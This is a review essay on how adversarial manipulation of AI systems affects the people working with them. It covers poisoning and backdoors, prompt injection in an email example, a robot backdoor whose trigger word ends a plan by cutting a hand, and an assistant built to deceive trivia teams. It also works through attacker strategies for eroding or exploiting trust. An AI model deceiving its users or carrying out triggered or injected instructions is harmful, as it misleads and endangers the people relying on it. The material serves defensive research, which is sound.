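# Effects of Adversarial Manipulation on Human-AI Teams: What Is Known and What Remains Unmeasured

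## What a human-AI team is, how it can be attacked, and what researchers measure

A human-AI team is one or more people working with an AI system to produce a single decision or task result. Examples are a doctor who reads scans alongside a detection program and a programmer who accepts code from an AI assistant. Adversarial manipulation is deliberate interference with the AI system's data, inputs, instructions, outputs or explanations by someone who wants to harm or steer its users. A compromised AI is one whose behaviour an attacker controls or has altered.

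How much harm an attack does depends on what those people then believe and do. Suppose an attacker makes the detection program miss a tumour. If the doctor sees the tumour anyway, the patient is not harmed. But if the doctor then decides that the program is worthless and stops using it, later patients may suffer considerable harm, even though the program works perfectly from then on.

### One adviser, or one member of a group

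In an experiment reported in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), people identified birds in photographs with help from an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. For each photograph, the person wrote down an answer, saw the classifier's prediction, and then made the final decision, either keeping the first answer or changing it. The task covered nine kinds of bird, and the classifier was right on 96% of test images.

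In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), three people and one AI assistant answered trivia questions as a group, so each person had to weigh the assistant's contributions against those of two other humans. Influence in such a group depends on how the members rate one another, and the assistant's standing could change with each question. The people did not know that the researchers had built the assistant to harm the team.

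Not everyone would call the bird-namer and her classifier a team. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report concerned mainly with military uses, requires a team member to be interdependent with the others and to have some autonomy, which excludes a soldier's helmet or map. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, adds shared goals and continuing negotiation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the team metaphor because it may lead users to expect too much of what he considers a tool. The broad definition is more useful for studying attacks, since an attacker can exploit an AI that only gives advice as well as one that is a full teammate. The strict definitions are still useful because they draw attention to the assumption that team members share goals. A compromised AI violates that assumption while appearing to satisfy it. The National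 Academies report warns against taking shared goals for granted.

### How attackers interfere

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the usual example, someone slightly alters a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign, though a driver still sees a stop sign.

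Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from or retrieves so that the model malfunctions later. For example, someone who slips misleading examples into a spam filter's training data can make it discard genuine mail. In one variety, called a backdoor or trojan, the model works normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a signal the attacker chose.

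Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which take in their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text. An attacker hides instructions in the material, and the model follows them. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise her inbox when one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to leave out a fraud warning from her bank.

Attacks on explanations target the reader's judgment. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied attacks that change how a language model frames its reasons so that people keep trusting a wrong answer. An everyday equivalent would be a budgeting app that recommends a bad loan and supports it with a calm, expert-sounding paragraph.

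### Two opposite aims

An attacker may want people to accept wrong outputs, the danger Fan and colleagues examined, or to abandon a system that works. Lu and colleagues studied the second kind of attacker, whose fake errors serve only to make the bird classifier look bad.

NIST's categories, set out by Vassilev and colleagues, do not quite capture the difference. They separate integrity violations, which force a system to produce the outputs an attacker wants, from availability breakdowns, which stop people from getting timely and reliable access to it. Lu and colleagues' attacker uses integrity violations, one image at a time, to cause something close to an availability breakdown. The classifier stays online and accurate on every image the attacker leaves alone, but people no longer follow its advice.

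The amount of restraint an attacker needs also depends on the aim. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* that attacks limit themselves, because conspicuous errors erode trust and the model's errors no longer affect people's decisions once they stop relying on it. An attacker who wants people to accept wrong answers therefore has to limit the errors and hide them among good advice, whereas loss of trust is the goal for an attacker who wants people to abandon the system. Since a fall in people's use of the AI can mean that an attack has failed or that it has succeeded, a study has to specify the attacker's aim before its results can be interpreted.

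### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the AI can help her when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what she does with the AI's output. The National Academies committee describes several steps between trust and reliance: trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and task demands then affect whether she acts on it.

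Lu and colleagues used two common measures of reliance:

Reliance fraction = final decisions that match the AI's answer ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = final decisions that match the AI's answer after an initial disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same two measures but calls them agreement fraction and switch fraction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker picks the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. If the two recommendations are the same, there is no way to know which one the decision-maker followed.

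An invented run of ten birds shows how far the measures can drift apart.

| Bird | Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong (same species) | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | right | right (she switches) |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | right | wrong (she keeps her own) |
| 10 | right | wrong | right (she keeps her own) |

Her final answer matches the AI's on birds 1 to 7, so her reliance fraction is 7/10, or 70%. She and the AI disagreed at first on birds 7 to 10, and she switched once, so her switch fraction is 1/4, or 25%. She had already given six of her seven matching answers before she saw the AI's prediction, so the 70% alone would make her seem to use the AI's advice more than she did.

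The classifier has agreed with her more often than not, so if asked how much she trusts it, she might well say 6 out of 7. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points to this pattern: people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, whatever they do when it disagrees. A second person might give the same ten first answers and rate his trust at 2, but be in a hurry and take the AI's answer every time it differs from his. His reliance fraction and switch fraction would both be 100%, and he would get eight birds right to her seven, because the AI was right on eight. He relies on the AI more than she does, even though he reports trusting it less. A study of an attack that only asked people how much they trusted the AI could therefore miss a change in what they did, or report a change in trust that did not affect their decisions.

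Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The woman in the example underrelied on birds 8 and 9. Whether she overrelied depends on which cases are counted. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases of initial disagreement. The AI was wrong in one of those, bird 10, and she did not follow it, so her overreliance is zero. The convention that Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view also includes bird 6, where she and the AI had separately made the same mistake, so her overreliance is one case in two, or 50%. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless the papers use the same convention.

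Underreliance is common even without an attacker. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, or 30.5% in total. An override was therefore about twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. This is partly because the AI was usually right, which gave participants more good advice to reject. The study's figures imply that the AI was right in roughly three-quarters of trials, so participants rejected a little over a quarter of its correct advice and about two-fifths of its incorrect advice. They could tell good advice from bad, but not well. An attacker who wants people to abandon a working system would be reinforcing a tendency many of them already have.

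Calculating the switch fraction requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one by asking for an answer both before and after the advice. People seldom write down a first opinion at work, so this more informative measure is harder to get outside a laboratory. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, which is another reason to be cautious about applying their numbers to professionals.

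### How an attack differs from an ordinary failure

An ordinary failure is an AI error that nobody caused on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws, including plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. An ordinary failure and an attack can look identical to the user, because both can produce the same error, such as a misidentified bird.

The difference is that an attacker chooses which cases the AI gets wrong. The AI in the example made two errors in ten. An attacker who wants the bird-namer to stop using it would put both errors on birds she knows well, where she will notice them and think less of the AI. An attacker who wants her to accept wrong answers would put them on birds she cannot identify. The error rate is 20% in both cases. To give their attacker this kind of choice, Lu and colleagues had 179 people label birds unaided, then trained a second model to predict which images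 people would feel sure about.

The attacker may also hide the pattern in the model's errors. People who work with an imperfect system learn where it tends to fail, such as on blurred photographs, and check it more closely there. A backdoor leaves them no such pattern to learn, because the model performs well on every input without the trigger.

An attacker may also adapt to the user. Lu and colleagues and Musaffar and colleagues both gave the attacker a model that estimates people's trust from their behaviour, and used those estimates to choose the attacker's next action. (Security researchers often use "adaptive" more narrowly, for an attacker who knows which defences are in place.) Ordinary errors tend to cluster where current conditions differ from the AI's training data, but nobody moves them in response to what the user just did.

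None of this proves that chosen errors do more damage than accidental ones. Attackers must spend resources and risk exposure, and researchers have yet to run the direct test, which would compare attacked and unattacked AI that make the same number of errors.

### What most attack research reports

Most research on attacks examines the AI and leaves out the people who work with it. In a 2025 paper, Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, the doctored inputs used in evasion attacks. They filtered the list by keyword and by how closely each abstract matched descriptions of human-related topics, then checked the results by hand. They found nine papers that engaged meaningfully with the human side. Such a filter will miss some papers, but it would have to miss hundreds to change the conclusion that few address the human side.

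The machine's error rate overstates the harm from an attack when people catch the errors, which is why Fan and colleagues consider an attack that fools only the model incomplete. If people keep avoiding the system after the attack has ended, the error rate understates the harm.

A backdoored kitchen robot is a good example of what such research leaves out. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), presented at a robotics conference in 2026, describes an attack on robots that use a language model to turn a spoken or written request into a list of steps. In the demonstration, a robot asked to serve an apple found the apple, put it on a cutting board and picked up a knife. Because the request contained a trigger word, the last step was to cut a hand. The knife and the hand were toys. The scenario is made more plausible by the fact that many robotics companies use models that somebody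 else has trained, as Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, pointed out in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*.

Across seven language models, each trigger produced the malicious plan in 97.3% to 100% of attempts, and accuracy on requests without a trigger stayed above 99%. In a household simulator, plans for ordinary requests succeeded about as often after the attack as before it. According to Popular Science, the researchers propose using another language model to review the robot's plan step by step as a defence.

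No people took part in the tests. Until the final cut, the robot did what someone waiting for a sliced apple would expect, so a bystander would have had only one movement of the arm in which to notice that something was wrong. Al Nahian and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would notice, switch the robot off in time, or use it again the next day.

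## Models of how an attack on the AI reaches the human decision

An attack can lower a team's accuracy by making the AI's answers worse or by changing what people do with them. Researchers can separate the two effects with simple arithmetic, and they use models of trust to try to explain how worse answers change what people do with them.

### Harm during an attack and harm after it

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on questions the person gets wrong. The person answers first and then sees the AI's answer. If they agree, she keeps her answer. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and she switches to the AI's answer with probability s, the switch fraction.

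Team accuracy = P(both right) + s × P(only the AI right) + (1 − s) × P(only the person right)

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and s is 0.6. Both are right on 63% of the questions, only the AI on 27%, and only the person on 7%. The team's accuracy is 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.82, or 82%.

An attacker then cuts the AI's accuracy to 0.60, but she still switches to its answer in 60% of disagreements. The team scores 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.64, which is worse than the 0.70 she would have scored alone. After the attack ends, the AI recovers, but she has become wary and switches to its answer in only 20% of disagreements. The team scores 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.74.

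| Stage | AI accuracy | Switch fraction | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| During the attack, habits unchanged | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| During the attack, already wary | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| After the attack, still wary | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

The attack causes 18 extra errors per 100 questions while it lasts. Afterwards, her wariness causes 8 extra errors per 100, even though a test of the AI alone would show a full recovery. Nothing in the example ends her wariness. If the attack covered 50 questions, it caused 9 extra errors, and her wariness will have caused as many after about 113 more questions.

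The same wariness helps while the attack is under way, as the third row shows. The reason is easier to see in a shorter form of the equation:

Team accuracy = person's accuracy + s × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

Relying less on the AI raises the team's score when the AI is worse than the person and lowers it when the AI is better. If an attack leaves the AI better than the person, it still does damage, and the person would add to that damage if they stopped relying on the AI.

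The shorter form also has a limitation. It contains only the two overall accuracies, so it implies that an attacker would gain nothing by choosing which questions the AI gets wrong. This follows from using a single switch fraction, which makes her as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a finer measure that counts only switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice. Suppose she can partly tell good advice from bad, and switches in 60% of disagreements when the AI is right but only 30% when it is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is 0.60 and its errors are scattered at random, the team's accuracy is 0.72. If the attacker puts as many errors as possible on questions she would get wrong anyway, the team's accuracy is 0.67, because when she and the AI are both wrong, their answers agree and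 she gets no warning.

People at work often see the AI's recommendation before forming their own answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, studied this arrangement for yes-or-no decisions and separated how much people rely on the AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. For example, if an AI is right on seven questions out of ten and a person accepts seven of its recommendations, her reliance is 70% whichever seven she accepts. She makes ten correct decisions if she accepts only the right recommendations, but four if she accepts all three wrong ones and four of the right ones. A study that reports only how far reliance fell after an attack therefore doesn't show how much accuracy was lost.

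These figures are all invented, and the arithmetic does not explain why s should fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Explaining that drop requires a model of how people respond to errors.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a tally of what a person has seen the machine do. They represent it with a Beta distribution, a curve showing how probable each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. One parameter of the curve grows by an amount w_s whenever the machine succeeds, and the other grows by w_f whenever it fails. If both parameters start at 1, then after n_s successes and n_f failures:

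Expected trust = (1 + w_s·n_s) / (2 + w_s·n_s + w_f·n_f)

Musaffar and colleagues used this version for their trivia teams. Guo and Yang estimated the starting values separately for each person because some people start out more trusting than others.

Suppose a failure counts twice as much as a success, so that w_s is 1 and w_f is 2. After eight successes, expected trust is 9/10, or 0.90. If the ninth attempt fails, trust drops to 9/12, or 0.75. If it succeeds, trust rises only to 10/11, or 0.91. After the failure, it takes 18 successes in a row for trust to return to 0.90. The drop is larger than the rise partly because failures count double, and partly because trust at 0.90 has much further to fall than to rise. With equal weights, the failure would still have cut trust to 0.82.

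A failure lowers trust less after a long record of success. After 80 successes, the same failure lowers expected trust from 0.99 to 0.96. An attacker who wants people to abandon the AI would therefore get a bigger drop by attacking early, while one who wants them to accept wrong answers could cause a few errors after a long good record without losing much trust. But timing has no lasting effect in the model. Ninety successes and ten failures produce an expected trust of 0.81 in any order. An error on an easy question also counts the same as an error on a hard one, although the experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that errors on questions people feel sure about do more damage.

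Human data support the claim that failures weigh more than successes. Guo and Yang used records from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, the model used data from the other 38, that person's first ten reports, and one new report every ten trials after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models that Guo and Yang had adapted to use the same information. For most participants, the weight on failures, w_f, was larger than the weight on successes, w_s.

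Guo and Yang found two groups of people who did not fit the model: one whose trust swung up and down, and one whose trust stayed low throughout. The second group included four people who almost always reported very little trust. In the trivia experiment, a rule that gave everyone an equal share was more accurate than a Beta-based model at predicting how players divided influence among themselves.

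The drones failed in ordinary ways and at a steady rate, which is a bigger problem for studying attacks. Guo and Yang assume constant ability, and an attack that starts halfway through violates that assumption. Because the model never discounts old successes, its expected trust for a person who had seen 80 successes and then ten failures in a row would still be 0.79, though many people would surely have concluded by then that something had broken.

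Trust can also spread between people. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams of several people and several robots, and adds second-hand experience. In the model, a person's trust in a robot rises when a colleague reports trusting it more than she does, by an amount that depends on how much she trusts the colleague. Reports of lower trust have a separate weight. If people behave this way, an attacker who makes the AI fail for one team member could reduce its use by others who never saw it fail.

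### Trust as a hidden state

A hidden Markov model treats trust as a state that can't be observed directly and estimates it from whether the person accepts or rejects advice. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses a simple version in which a person supervises a robot doing collection tasks and her trust is either high or low. One set of probabilities describes how her trust changes after each attempt, and another describes how likely she is to let the robot carry on at each level of trust.

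Suppose a person accepts the AI's advice 90% of the time when her trust is high and 30% when it is low. If an observer who considers the two states equally likely sees her reject a recommendation, the observer should put the probability of low trust at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. An attacker who can watch her choices can make the same calculation.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted a model of this kind to the choices of 245 people. Each participant judged from 20 profiles whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned straight after each decision whether it was correct. A model with three levels of trust fitted best and predicted individuals' choices better than several alternatives, including one in which people weighed costs against benefits.

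In the fitted model, people with high trust were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay at that level right after accepting correct advice than right after accepting wrong advice. Removing this feedback from the model worsened its predictions more than removing task details did. Li and colleagues caution that the model may not work where people do not get immediate feedback.

Lu and colleagues adapted the model for an attacker who wants people to stop using the AI. Their version has two inputs: whether the person probably feels sure of her own answer, and whether the attacker has tampered with the AI's. It leaves out feedback on correctness, although that strongly affected the earlier model's predictions. They reason that people may sense an attack from the AI's answer itself, such as when it calls an obvious gull a sparrow.

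The attacker updates an estimate of the person's trust each time the person accepts or rejects the AI's advice, then works out whether the expected gain from attacking the next question outweighs the penalty. In the tests, the attacker looked two questions ahead, gained 0.5 points each time the person rejected the advice, and lost between 0 and 0.3 points for each attack. In some tests, the penalty rose with every attack to represent a growing risk of exposure.

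Lu and colleagues ran these tests on simulated people, generated by a model fitted to participants' choices in their bird experiment. The attacker learned from 500 of them and was tested on new groups of 50. The planned strategy did about as well as attacking every time when the penalty for each attack was low, and about as well as never attacking when it was high. At moderate penalties it beat both, and it also beat attacking at random and attacking whenever people were likely to feel sure. It again beat the other strategies on an invented population that mixed sceptics, who seldom accepted any advice, with enthusiasts, whose acceptance fell from 90% to 20% when the AI was wrong on an easy question.

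Li and colleagues used recorded behaviour, which can show whether a model predicts what people did, but not what they would have done if an attacker had chosen differently, because one changed answer early on may alter every later choice. Simulation lets researchers try any sequence of attacks, but it only shows whether an attacker can exploit people who behave as the researchers specified. In the first of Lu and colleagues' tests, the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the attacker was learning, so the attacker's model of them was unlikely to be far wrong.

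The scoring also gives the attacker points for every rejection, including when a person correctly rejects a sabotaged answer. Some of the gain from a well-timed attack may therefore come from people catching errors, which the equation for team accuracy would count in the team's favour.

### Exhausting the person as well as the machine

An attacker can do harm without making the AI give wrong answers. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) describes dual denial of decision, an attack that uses up both computing power and human attention. It builds on sponge attacks, in which someone feeds a model inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. In many human-AI teams, the AI passes the cases it is unsure about to a person, so an attacker who makes more cases look uncertain can also add to that person's workload.

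A moderator might review the posts that an AI cannot classify. On a normal day the AI refers 50 posts, which gives her nearly ten minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. If an attacker floods the site with borderline posts and the number rises to 150, she has just over three minutes for each. She can rush, let a queue build up, or approve posts without checking them properly. The AI may still be as accurate on the posts it decides itself, in which case its error rate would not reveal the attack.

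The same exhaustion would hurt a team in which the person and the AI both answer every question. If fatigue lowered the person's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.55 in the earlier example, with the AI still at 0.90 and s at 0.6, the team would score 0.76 instead of 0.82. The person might also start accepting the AI's answers without checking them, which would raise s. That would help while the AI remained accurate, but it would lead to many more errors if the attacker then tampered with the AI.

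Tag and colleagues present scenarios from several fields but no experiment. They cite earlier research with human data to support the premise that people become less accurate when they have to stay alert for long periods or handle too much at once. No one has tested whether an attacker can produce enough uncertain cases to overload a real team before anyone notices and blocks the source. A team with a spare reviewer or a limit on submissions might be hard to overload. The effect on reviewers is still worth measuring, since most attack research would record an AI that declines to answer as a safe outcome.

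### Four observations about human factors

In their 2025 position paper, Fan and colleagues make four observations about people who work with an AI under attack. In each case, they take a claim about people from earlier experiments and draw a conclusion about attackers. The claims are much better supported than the conclusions.

They start from the premise that trust depends mainly on performance. Several experiments they cite found that people place more trust in more accurate systems and hesitate to use a system after a few conspicuous errors, and the drone data fit that pattern. They base their argument that attacks are self-limiting on this evidence.

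Reliance also depends on factors other than performance, including self-confidence, risk, complexity and time pressure, which Fan and colleagues discuss. Experiments suggest that each factor affects reliance, but not always in the same direction. Some found that people trusted AI more on simple tasks, some found more trust on complex tasks, and some found the least trust at intermediate complexity. On risk, the position paper cites studies in which people used AI more when errors were costly, yet in its equations reliance falls as risk rises. An attacker who used these factors to choose a target could easily choose the wrong one.

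Third, people check the AI's output, override it or step in, and an attack has to get past them. Studies of clinicians who reject suggestions that conflict with what they know about a patient support this. Those studies did not set out to measure how often such checks stop a deliberate attack.

People make these decisions in sequence, and each experience affects the next decision. Experiments on past experience, including the one by Li and colleagues, support this. Fan and colleagues infer from this that an attacker could let the AI perform well until people relax their checks, and then attack.

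In one simulation, a person has a reliance score and follows the AI whenever the score is at least 0.7. After each task, her new score is a weighted average of the old score (weight 0.8) and her latest assessment of the AI (weight 0.2). If she starts at 0.8 and gives the AI 0.3 on an attacked task, her score falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, so she still follows the AI. If a second attack comes on the next task and she again gives the AI 0.3, her score falls to 0.62 and she begins to answer for herself.

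When the AI was right 80% of the time and the person 90%, two attacks in ten tasks did the most harm, and further attacks either added no harm or reduced it. Two attacks worked best when one came at the start and the other at the end, because good answers in between restored some of the person's reliance on the AI. The person's accuracy mattered more than the AI's.

These results depend heavily on the simulation's settings. In the main simulation, a person who has stopped trusting the AI gives it a score of at most 0.3 on the next task, whether or not anyone attacks. A reliance score of 0.69 then falls to 0.61 or lower, so distrust leads to more distrust and additional attacks have little further effect. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed update rules simplify human behaviour and that their model covers only one person at a time.

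The advice to wait before attacking also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Suppose an attacker can attack once in ten tasks, the attack always causes an error if the person trusts the AI, and she permanently stops using the AI after seeing the attack. With the simulation's accuracies, attacking on the first task leads to an expected 1.9 errors, and attacking on the last leads to 2.8. The difference comes entirely from ordinary AI errors that she would have avoided by working alone. With the accuracies from the start of this section, 0.70 for the person and 0.90 for the AI, the early attack leads to more errors than the late one, 3.7 compared with 1.9, because it makes her stop using an AI that is more accurate than she is.

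### What the models take for granted

The trust models work best when people quickly find out whether the AI was right. The drone operators and the participants who guessed incomes got this feedback, but a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults, and she never learns whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. Earlier research cited by Lu and colleagues found that people without quick feedback judge an AI partly by how often it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. The loan officer may therefore never count a wrong answer against the AI if she cannot judge the question herself.

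An attacker might also tamper with the feedback. Imani and Lan (2026) raise this possibility for teams of drones and other autonomous systems in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, but offer no experiment. In the Beta model with the weights used above, expected trust is 0.44 for an AI that gets six answers right and four wrong. If the attacker makes all ten answers look right, expected trust rises to 0.92.

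The Beta model also assumes that a person's sensitivity to failure stays the same. It gives each person one value of w_f, estimated in the drone study from a single session of about an hour. Li and colleagues found some evidence that sensitivity depends on the situation. Their participants lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong decision, and trust changed less readily when the penalty was higher. A weight measured in a low-stakes game may therefore be wrong for a hospital, and it may also change during a long attack, as people get used to errors or lose patience with them.

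The models also leave out suspicion. They treat an error as evidence of how good the AI is, but someone who suspects an attacker may see it as evidence of what the attacker wants. If she learns that an attacker caused the errors and that engineers have fixed the flaw, she might disregard the errors entirely, or she might stop counting the AI's successes, since a patient attacker would have supplied those too. The Beta model predicts the same trust in both cases because it counts only the AI's successes and failures, not what she thinks caused them.

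## Experiments in which an adversary chooses when the AI errs

Among experiments with real people, the bird experiment by Lu and colleagues most directly tests whether it matters which questions an attacked AI gets wrong. The participants were U.S. workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the results cover the 225 who passed two attention checks.

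Each person identified 26 birds with the classifier's help. The first phase had 16 photographs, half showing birds that people tend to find easy, and the attacker made the classifier get five of the 16 wrong. In the second phase, everyone saw the same ten photographs of middling difficulty. There were no attacks, and the classifier was right about all ten.

Lu and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in two ways. The attacker either picked the five photographs at random or chose those that people were most likely to feel sure about. The classifier's wrong answer was either a random species or the species least similar to the pictured bird by the classifier's own measure.

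### Errors on birds that people recognise

People relied significantly less on the classifier in the second phase if its earlier errors had been on birds they probably felt sure about (p = 0.031 for reliance fraction). They also reported less trust at the end, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In a survey between the two phases, people who had seen errors on easy birds also tended to rate the classifier as less competent, less reliable and harder to understand. The type of wrong answer made no significant difference.

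Timing had small effects, accounting for about 2% of the variation between people in reliance (η² = 0.021) and 1.5% in trust (η² = 0.015). If the scores followed a bell curve, a person whose classifier failed on easy birds would have relied on it less than a person from the random-timing groups about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if timing had no effect.

The classifier was right about all ten of the later birds, so participants were right exactly when they agreed with it. The reliance fraction in the second phase is therefore also their final accuracy, and the people who had seen errors on easy birds went on to make more mistakes after the attack had stopped.

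It is less clear that they made those mistakes because they had become less willing to follow the classifier. The switch fraction, which counts only cases of initial disagreement, did not differ significantly between the groups. A person who knows fewer birds will match the classifier less often even if she is just as willing to switch. If two people each switch in half of their disagreements, but one identifies six of the ten birds unaided and the other identifies four, their reliance fractions are 80% and 70%. Random assignment only approximately balances such differences in skill. The attacks might also have made people less able to identify birds themselves, since someone who has just seen a classifier call a gull a sparrow may become less sure what a gull looks like.

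Willingness to switch may also have fallen, with the measure too noisy to show it. On birds of medium difficulty, a typical participant would have disagreed with the classifier on perhaps half of the ten, leaving about five decisions per person to measure.

The lack of an effect from the type of wrong answer is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues suspect that the birds the network treats as dissimilar don't look that way to people, so the supposedly worst answers may have looked no more absurd than the random ones. It is still unknown whether absurd errors do more damage than plausible ones.

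### Why easy cases might count for more

The experiment built on the earlier finding that people judge an AI partly by the questions they feel sure about, here the birds they can name themselves. Those questions can give a misleading picture of the AI's accuracy. Assuming the classifier got the 11 untouched photographs right, its accuracy in the first phase was about 69% in every group. When the attacker chose at random, two or three of the five errors fell on the eight easy birds on average, so a person who judged by those birds alone would also have estimated about 69%. When the attacker put all five errors on easy birds, that person would have seen three correct answers out of eight and estimated 38%.

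Lu and colleagues found a smaller difference in reliance than a gap between 69% and 38% should have produced if people judged an AI this way. One reason may be that people sometimes accept wrong answers they are capable of spotting. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals with help from a machine learning system. People trusted its wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right, even if they knew a lot about machine learning or had information that its confidence was low. No attacker caused those errors, but people could miss an attacker's errors on easy questions in the same way.

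Musaffar and colleagues suggest that errors on easy questions may explain why their trivia teams lost faith in the AI assistant faster than they revised their opinions of one another. They also suggest that players arrived with high expectations from using systems such as ChatGPT. They tested neither explanation. The rules of the attack weaken the first somewhat, because they made the assistant answer correctly whenever all three people did, so it never made the most conspicuous kind of error.

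Lu and colleagues recommend making a model especially robust on cases that people find easy, or planting decoys among those cases to detect attacks. Neither measure would do much against an attacker who targets hard cases to get people to accept wrong answers.

### A comparison between attacks

All four groups experienced attacks, and no participants reported their trust before the attacks began, so the experiment can compare attacks with one another but cannot estimate the effect of being attacked at all. It therefore cannot show how much of any lost reliance came from targeting easy birds and how much came from the errors themselves. Suppose that reliance was 75% after random attacks and 70% after attacks on easy birds. Targeting easy birds would account for 5 of the 6 points lost if an unattacked group would have scored 76%, but only 5 of the 25 points lost if it would have scored 95%.

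The experiment holds the number of attacks constant, which brings it close to a matched-error comparison of attacked and unattacked AI. But the random attacks do not represent ordinary failure well. An unattacked classifier is likely to fail on blurred or unusual photographs, which people often find hard too. People would notice fewer of those errors than of random ones, so the real gap between an attack on easy cases and ordinary failure could be larger than the gap in the experiment.

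The measure of confidence is also indirect. Lu and colleagues inferred it from how much the 179 people in their pilot study agreed about each photograph, rather than asking participants how sure they felt. Each person in the pilot labelled 20 photographs from a collection of about 540, so each photograph received six or seven labels on average, and one person's answer could move its score by about 15 percentage points. The model trained to predict high or low agreement from the image was right 87% of the time.

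Agreement can also differ from confidence. Several people may make the same guess without much conviction, and a keen birdwatcher may be certain about a bird that divides everyone else. These mismatches would probably shrink the measured difference between the groups, so errors on birds that a particular person feels sure about might do more damage than the experiment found. Still, a real attacker would usually have to rely on the same kind of estimate, and the result shows that a rough estimate can be enough to do damage.

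If people saw the altered photographs, the attack might have affected how they perceived the images as well as their opinion of the classifier. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that such alterations can change how people classify an image, though they affect machines far more. This effect is unlikely to explain the main result, which comes from the unaltered photographs in the second phase.

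### Steering people through rewards

The attacks in the bird experiment were fixed in advance, and Lu and colleagues tested their adaptive attacker only on simulated people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan had already tested trained adversaries on real people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), but their tasks had no AI adviser.

The researchers first recorded how people behaved in each task under ordinary conditions. They used these records to train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events, to predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this network, because training it on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited through Mechanical Turk.

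| Task | People used to train the model | People tested | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | When each square paid | 70% of choices went to the adversary's target |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | When the rare shapes appeared | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 with one adversary, 155 with another | How much the partner repaid | Each adversary moved earnings in the direction it was trained to |

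In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and earned a cent for every smiley face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. In simulations, the adversary first assigned rewards repeatedly to the target square, the one it was steering people toward. Once the simulated person was choosing that square consistently, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to pick it, so those rewards went uncollected. If the simulated person switched squares, the adversary temporarily rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

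The adversary's success depended on a good model of its victim. Against the network trained on human choices, it steered 76% of choices to the target, whereas an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm steered 58%.

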